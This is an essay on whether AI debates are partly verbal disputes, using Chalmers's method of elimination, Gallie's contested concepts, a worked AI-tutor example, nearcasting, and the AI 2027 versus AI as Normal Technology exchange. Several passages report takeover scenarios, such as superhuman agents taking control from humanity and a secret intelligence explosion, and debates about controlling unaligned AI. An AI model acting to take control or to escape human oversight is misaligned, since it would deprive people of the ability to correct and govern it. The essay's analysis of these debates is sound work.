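OpenAI and Microsoft removed "AGI" from their payment terms, so their payments no longer depend on what the word means. People who argue about AI can sometimes drop a troublesome word too. A more demanding proposal is that they should agree on a claim's scope, meaning the capability level and time period it covers, before they argue about it.

### The argument for agreeing first

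The argument runs like this:

1. A claim about a use of AI can be true at one capability level or in one period and false at another.
2. Speakers often state neither, and they often have different ones in mind.
3. One speaker can then assert a sentence and another can deny it, although they agree about what every system can do and when.
4. Therefore some disagreements about AI are only about words.
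5. Therefore people should agree on the scope of a claim before they argue about it.

Some disagreements about AI seem to be only about words. Whether that means people should agree on a scope before they debate depends on what is wrong with a claim that lacks one.

A claim about AI can make sense without specifying a system, contrary to the strong view that such a claim is meaningless. "AI will never teach a child to read" doesn't specify a system, but everyone understands it, and a single program that taught a child to read would refute it. People can also misunderstand each other about the sentence, which would be impossible if it meant nothing.

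The weak view, that nobody can assess a claim about AI until they know which systems and years it covers, is more plausible but has exceptions. "AI needs electricity" is true of every system a speaker is likely to mean, so a listener can accept it at once. The weak view holds when a claim is true for some of the things the speaker might mean and false for others. For example, whether "AI can mark school essays" is true depends on the essays, the standard of marking and the year.

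Even then, the weak view is a reason to state a scope, not to agree on one. If an economist says she is discussing the tools of 2026 and a philosopher says he is discussing superintelligence, each can assess the other's claims. They need a common scope only to find out whether they contradict each other.

### Barring the disputed word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), describes a way to find out whether people disagree about anything except words. He starts with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the tree stays between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel, though they agree about where both of them are. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it,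 because the squirrel faces him the whole time.

Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal if it arises wholly because the people involved disagree about what some expression means. The same sentence can therefore cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real dispute between another pair. A dispute can also be partly verbal. His account covers cases where people have different comparisons in mind, as when one person says Michael Jordan is tall, meaning for an academic, and another denies it, meaning for a basketball player. "AI writes well" is ambiguous in the same way, since the comparison might be with an average adult or a novelist.

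His test, the *method of elimination*, has three steps:

1. Bar the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word that the two people still disagree about, and that is part of their original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it probably was.

As a rough guide, the new sentence is part of the original dispute if settling it either way would settle the original too. When people disagree about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with two labelled versions. "AGI" could become "AGI<sub>1</sub>" for OpenAI's definition and "AGI<sub>2</sub>" for Voss's. If the two people agree about everything that AGI<sub>1</sub> and AGI<sub>2</sub> can do and when each will arrive, it matters little which one is called "AGI".

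Barring the disputed word doesn't always work as a test. Some ideas, such as moral goodness, may be so basic that no other words can express them, so people who bar the word can't state a real disagreement. Cohnitz notes that some philosophers doubt whether merely verbal disputes are always easy to detect or resolve. Chalmers also accepts that words sometimes matter in themselves, especially in law. For example, a judge applying a ban on "artificial superintelligence" can't set the term aside.

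### An argument about AI tutors

Suppose Ana teaches maths at a secondary school in England and Ben writes educational software. Ana says that AI tutors will never replace teachers. Ben says they will replace most teachers. A friend asks them to continue the debate without using the terms "AI tutor" and "replace".

Ana says the chatbot her school bought in 2026 can't keep a bored thirteen-year-old working for an hour, and that next year's version won't either. Ben agrees, but says that by 2040 a program will explain algebra to a willing sixteen-year-old as well as an average maths teacher can. Ana thinks that is quite likely. If they meant nothing more than this, their dispute was only verbal. She was thinking of near-term AI and a difficult pupil, while he was thinking of a later system and a willing pupil.

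The friend then tries another sentence: "In 2040, state schools in England will employ at least half as many maths teachers per pupil as they do now." Ana accepts it and Ben rejects it. Neither could change their mind about it without giving up their original claim. By Chalmers's test, they had a real disagreement about employment as well as a verbal one about AI.

If Ana and Ben stop using the term "maths teacher", part of that disagreement may disappear too. Ben expects schools to keep an adult in every classroom to supervise, and Ana might call that adult a teacher. They may agree that schools will pay fewer people to explain maths, and as many as before to supervise. Or they may still disagree because Ana thinks that pupils work harder for a person who explains the subject than for a program, which researchers could test.

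Perhaps Ana also thinks that children should learn from people even if a program teaches them equally well. Agreeing on the capability level and the period won't settle that question, because her view applies to every level and period.

### Vague words that work well enough

One objection is that people reason successfully with vague words all the time. The blogger Scott Alexander argues this way in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker, a psychologist, had complained that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity, whereas any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will exceed human intelligence. He says his argument needs "nothing more complicated or philosophically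 dubious than this".

Alexander is right about GPT-3 and GPT-6, because the newer model is better at almost any task that might be used to compare them. Comparing an AI system with people is harder when its capability is jagged, because the result can then depend on which tasks are chosen. He can still leave the word vague if he only wants to show that AI will eventually exceed people, as long as he can defend the bridging premise that models will keep improving at everything. He would need to name the tasks to say when this will happen.

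A debate's scope needs to be only as precise as its question requires. A parent who asks whether chatbots have improved since 2020 doesn't need a definition of intelligence, but a head teacher deciding whether to hire another maths teacher needs to know what the software will be able to do by September.

Vague words also cause more trouble when they have recently acquired a second meaning. When Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explained that he was not using the word as Trump's new name for AI. Without that explanation, readers could have taken his warning to be about any kind of AI, including spam filters.

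### When people dispute the capability itself

Agreeing on a capability level first can look unfair to someone who doubts AI will ever reach it. If she thinks superintelligence is impossible, she may feel she has lost a debate about how to govern it before the debate starts.

But she only has to agree on a description, and she can still deny that anything will ever fit it. Astronomers can agree on what would count as a ninth planet in the solar system while disagreeing about whether one exists.

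The objection is stronger when one side thinks the description itself makes no sense. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they wrote with some of their opponents, reports that they also think whether something is AGI depends on both the system and its environment. If so, it may be a mistake to speak of a system as having a capability level by itself. A tutoring program, for instance, might teach well in a quiet classroom with a good supervisor but badly in a noisy classroom without one.

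That is a reason to include the setting in the scope rather than leave the scope out. The definitions of human-level AI do this when they specify what help a system may have. The two sides could also replace the word "superintelligence" with an achievement that both understand, such as running a car factory at a profit for a year without human staff, and then argue about whether and when AI will do it.

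### Definitions that favour one side

Definitions also contain value judgements, so whoever chooses one may gain an advantage. In a debate about AI and old age, for example, the definition in OpenAI's charter would leave out the unpaid care that relatives give.

Some words may be impossible to define to everyone's satisfaction. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that people will always dispute the proper use of certain concepts, such as art and democracy, with good arguments on every side. One person may think democracy is mainly the power of a majority to remove a government, another that it is equal access to office, and a third that it is active participation by citizens.

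He explained the idea with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. One team specialises in speed and another in direction. There are no points or judges, and each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they sincerely believe it plays best. All the teams developed their styles by imitating the same admired example, but they disagree about what was best about it. Supporters can win each other over by argument, but no rule decides who is right.

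Gallie gave seven conditions. The last two are there to separate an essentially contested concept from a merely confused one, where people use one word for two things and could stop arguing if they noticed. "Intelligence" meets the conditions better than "AGI" does:

| Gallie's condition | "Intelligence" | "AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| It names a valued achievement | Yes | Often, though some people use it as a warning |
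| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as memory, reasoning and learning | Yes |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes |
| Its standards change in ways nobody can predict | Yes; skill at chess once seemed better evidence of it | Yes |
| People know that others contest their use of it | Yes | Yes |
| They all accept the authority of one original example | Roughly, the human mind | Roughly, the range of human abilities |
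| Competition between uses helps to develop the achievement | Perhaps, by producing better tests | Doubtful, since some definitions serve products and contracts |

People can separate the meanings of "AGI" and lose little if it is mostly a confused concept. If "intelligence" is essentially contested, separating its meanings won't end the dispute over which kind of mental ability deserves the most admiration, but two people can discuss whether a program will be able to teach algebra by 2030 without settling that dispute.

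The worry about unfair definitions has a similar answer. People can use a definition to discuss one claim without accepting that it is correct, then repeat the discussion with a rival definition. This helps less when the worry is about which subject to discuss. A parliamentary committee that spends all its hearings on superintelligence may never discuss biased software, however fairly it defines its terms.

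### Agreeing on what to do

People can sometimes act together without agreeing on a scope. In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. They recommend such agreements when the underlying disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent.

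One example from Stix and Maas is a set of norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse. Some researchers would support such norms because language models can spread misinformation now, and others because publishing everything could be dangerous once AI is much more advanced. Stix and Maas also suggest cooperation on military AI, disinformation, and software that secretly shapes what people believe. Near-term critics worry that companies will use such software to manipulate customers, while people with long-term concerns worry that one generation could use it to impose its values on all later ones.

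To show that unity helps, they cite the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems, whose agreement on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. They contrast this with a public quarrel in 2003 that divided nanotechnology researchers. These are only a few cases, and a treaty depends on much more than unity among scientists.

Stix and Maas admit that such agreements have drawbacks. An agreement may collapse when AI changes, because nobody has worked out where the shared support ends. It may also cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. Or people may agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible development", which requires nothing in particular. In RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues say that people must keep "meaningful agency" as they live alongside AI. Almost everyone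 could accept that, but a law based on it would have to specify which decisions must stay with people.

This objection shows that people can cooperate without first agreeing on a scope. It is strongest for policies that are useful at many capability levels, such as keeping records of accidents. It doesn't apply to the Sanders and Casar bill, because legislators can't ban systems above a certain capability level without deciding what that level is.

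### Conditional claims and nearcasting

People who disagree about what AI will be able to do can still discuss its effects by making conditional claims, such as "If AI can do X by a certain date, then Y will follow." Ana and Ben could discuss what schools would do with an excellent maths program without agreeing on whether anyone will build one. Nordmann warned against forgetting the "if" when drawing the conclusion.

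Conditional claims also help to locate a disagreement. Let *C* be the event that an excellent maths program is on sale by 2032, and *E* the event that schools employ fewer than half as many maths teachers per pupil by 2040. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) P(*E* | *C*) + P(not *C*) P(*E* | not *C*)

where P(*E* | *C*) is the probability of *E* if *C* happens. Suppose Ana and Ben both give *E* a 60 per cent chance with the program and a 5 per cent chance without it. If Ana thinks the program itself is 30 per cent likely and Ben thinks it is 90 per cent likely, she should put the chance of *E* at 21.5 per cent and he should put it at 54.5 per cent. They agree completely about how schools would respond, and differ only about the technology.

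Suppose a colleague of Ana's agrees with Ben that the program is 90 per cent likely, but gives *E* only a 20 per cent chance if the program arrives and the same 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. His overall figure is then 18.5 per cent, close to Ana's, but for an almost opposite reason. An early release of the program should make Ana much more worried about teachers' jobs but hardly affect her colleague.

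In 2022, Holden Karnofsky proposed a kind of conditional reasoning he calls *nearcasting*. A nearcaster asks what people should do if transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. The name comes from "nowcasting", as when a pollster estimates who would win an election held today.

Karnofsky's own nearcast concerns an imaginary company, Magma, that expects to be able to build AI that can automate scientific research within a year. Magma uses methods like those of current companies, and it can delay a release by 6 to 24 months for safety without a careless competitor overtaking it. Given these assumptions, he can ask what Magma should test, when it should release the system and what it should use the system for.

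The method has several advantages. Today's world is easier to picture than the world of 2060. If transformative AI does come soon, people will have little time to think, so advance work on that case is especially useful. Researchers can also repeat it every few years and see how their advice changes. But Karnofsky accepts that nearcasts are much less trustworthy than good natural science, and that his scenario probably makes the change from today's world to a transformed one too sudden. A nearcast gives advice for one scope, and someone still has to ask how the advice would differ if transformative AI took longer or was built in a different way.

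Ana could nearcast by imagining that an excellent maths program goes on sale next September. Her school would have the same building, exams and number of adults, so she could ask who would supervise the pupils and what the maths teachers would do. She would learn less about 2040, when the exams might have changed too.

### The tutor claim with its scope stated

Whichever method people use, it helps to name specific abilities instead of "intelligence". For a tutoring program, we might want to know whether it can notice that a pupil is guessing, or work out why she keeps adding the denominators of two fractions. Chalmers similarly advises philosophers to ask what we want to use the idea of belief for and which mental states can serve that purpose, instead of asking what a belief really is.

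The ability under debate should also be that of the product people will use. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the World Bank, Narayanan says that tests of AI models don't show whether products are useful. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems shows that it can do mathematics, but is weak evidence that it can teach fractions to a reluctant child.

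Ben could rewrite "AI tutors will replace most teachers" like this:

"By September 2030, a company will sell a program that teaches the whole two-year maths course for GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at about 16. It will cost at most £100 per pupil a year, and one adult with no training in maths will supervise each class. In a large randomised trial, pupils who use it will do at least as well on average as pupils with a qualified maths teacher, and no more of them will fail. By September 2035, schools that use it will employ at least 30 per cent fewer maths teachers per pupil than similar schools that don't."

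| Part of the scope | What Ben specifies | What he no longer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The whole GCSE maths course | Whether explaining one topic is enough |
| People | Qualified maths teachers | Whether to compare it with a parent or a star teacher |
| Reliability | Average results and the number who fail | Whether a good average could hide many failures |
| Help | One adult per class, with no maths training | Whether a maths teacher is quietly doing the work |
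| Cost | £100 per pupil a year, plus the adult's wages | Whether only rich schools could afford it |
| Date | On sale by September 2030 | Whether "will" means next year or next century |
| Window of effects | Five years, to September 2035 | When to count the teachers |

Even now, nobody can check the claim about results when the program goes on sale, because pupils who start the course in September 2030 will not take their exams until summer 2032. The comparison with similar schools also matters, because a national shortage could reduce the number of maths teachers everywhere even if AI played no part.

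Extra detail makes the claim easier to check but also more likely to be false. If the seven parts were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being right, the whole claim would have about a 48 per cent chance. When it fails, people should therefore look at which part failed, as they can with Turing's prediction. If the program cost £110, the claim would be only slightly wrong, but if it suited only willing pupils, Ana would have been right about something important.

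### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Two works from April 2025 are a good test of whether stating the scope helps in a real dispute. One of them, *AI 2027*, is a story-like forecast by Kokotajlo and his colleagues. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), AI agents in the story become better than people at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China enter an arms race. The story ends, according to Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, with superhuman agents able to take control from humanity.

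Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformative effects of AI to take decades. They call AI a "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend treating it as a tool that people can control. They don't claim that progress will then stop, and they write "We do not know" about what comes after the advanced but controllable AI they describe.

The word "normal" causes some of the trouble. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) treats "Is artificial intelligence normal?" as the fundamental question, but Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as normal. In an interview with Narayanan for Persuasion (2026), the interviewer objected that something on the scale of electricity still felt "pretty abnormal", even if it took decades. Narayanan replied that AI was a technology to take seriously. Narayanan and the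 interviewer seem to differ here only about the word, since both could say that AI may matter as much as electricity and take decades to do so.

Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini did something similar on a larger scale at a workshop in July 2025. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. In November, they published the joint essay in *Asterisk* with Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

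The two sides began by defining "strong AGI" as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans. Both then accepted that AI is broadly a normal technology before strong AGI, though the *AI 2027* side added that it might stop being normal somewhat earlier. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. The two titles had seemed to contradict each other partly because *AI as Normal Technology* was mainly about the world before strong AGI and *AI 2027* was about how soon strong AGI would arrive.

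| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI normal before strong AGI? | Broadly yes | Yes |
| Would strong AGI in the next decade be normal? | No | No |
| When might it arrive? | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon; people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| What would it take to build it? | Probably the automation of AI research | Long experience of the real world |
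| Do high scores on tests of AI research show that automation is close? | They are important evidence | They are weak evidence |
| Can people control very advanced AI without solving alignment? | Probably not once it is far beyond them | Other safeguards will help to manage it |

*Alignment* here means training AI to behave in line with people's values and expectations. Both sides agreed that nobody had achieved this even for current systems.

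Despite their deeper disagreements, both sides could recommend many of the same policies. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and they opposed letting current AI control critical systems. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, although only *AI 2027* predicted one. This supports Stix and Maas, because people with very different forecasts agreed on fairly specific measures.

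Some of the authors' agreement about the future is weaker than it looks. They thought it "possible" that AI would outscore the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Two people can both call an event possible when one gives it a 10 per cent chance and the other gives it 90 per cent. The authors would have learned more about how far they agreed by exchanging probabilities.

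Agreement also doesn't make a forecast right. Both sides expected that AI might master tests including ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6 Astra has since mastered that one with the more favourable harness, so that forecast has done well. But both also expected that AI would probably still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. If OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is correct, its model found it with little human help, and mathematics counts as science, then both sides were wrong by more than two years.

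### Disagreements that remain

Stating the scope did not bring the two sides much closer on the main question. In Bankless' *AI DEBATE*, from June 2025, Kokotajlo argued that an intelligence explosion was approaching fast, while Narayanan argued that AI is controllable and will reshape society slowly. A year later, and seven months after the joint essay, Kokotajlo and Kapoor appeared together on Hard Fork (2026). According to the programme's description, Kapoor still expected AI to spread like a normal technology, and Kokotajlo still expected an unprecedented acceleration very soon.

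Several of the disagreements between Kokotajlo's group and Narayanan and Kapoor already had a scope. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by AI Futures Project, argued against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. One is that advanced AI, "once it exists", will be slow to spread. That thesis takes the capability as given and concerns only its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety worries will slow adoption, perhaps for decades, and defining advanced AI won't settle whether they are right. Another of the six, that people shouldn't prepare for risks that are not immediate enough, is about priorities.

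Evidence might settle some of the rest. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their own work, describes an August 2026 essay in which they argue from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. This bears directly on whether AI will soon automate such research, but two cases are not many, and the finding doesn't rule out that the next model could do it. The joint essay also mentions its authors' ongoing work on measurements that could show which future was coming before it arrived.

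Such measurements also need a scope. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a reader's report that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. The test as reported has a date but no success rate. Astra can operate a computer by itself but failed more than a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, so Kokotajlo could call it a working assistant and Narayanan could call it unreliable.

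People can also agree about AI's capability and still disagree about its danger. The technologist Jerry Kaplan has argued that we may already have something like AGI, but in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he compares the chance that AI will wipe out humanity to the chance that aliens will land tomorrow. Someone who fears extinction could accept everything he says about current systems and reject the comparison.

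In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira debated a similar opponent, the AI commentator Prakash Narayanan. They agreed about how fast AI was advancing. Narayanan expected AI to begin improving itself within a year and thought it might already be smarter than any individual human. Yet he put the chance of "doom" by 2050 at "literally zero", because he expected that competition and the need for someone to pay for every data centre would stop any one AI from taking over. Shapira considered a forecast of zero unreasonable.

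Even here, part of the dispute may be about the word "doom". Prakash gave a 5 per cent chance that by 2050 everyone would have replaced their human body with a silicon one. Many people would call that doom, but he evidently would not. If the two men dropped the word and estimated the chance that no biological humans would be alive in 2050, Prakash's answer could hardly be zero. They would still disagree about whether competition between AI systems would protect people who wanted to keep their bodies.
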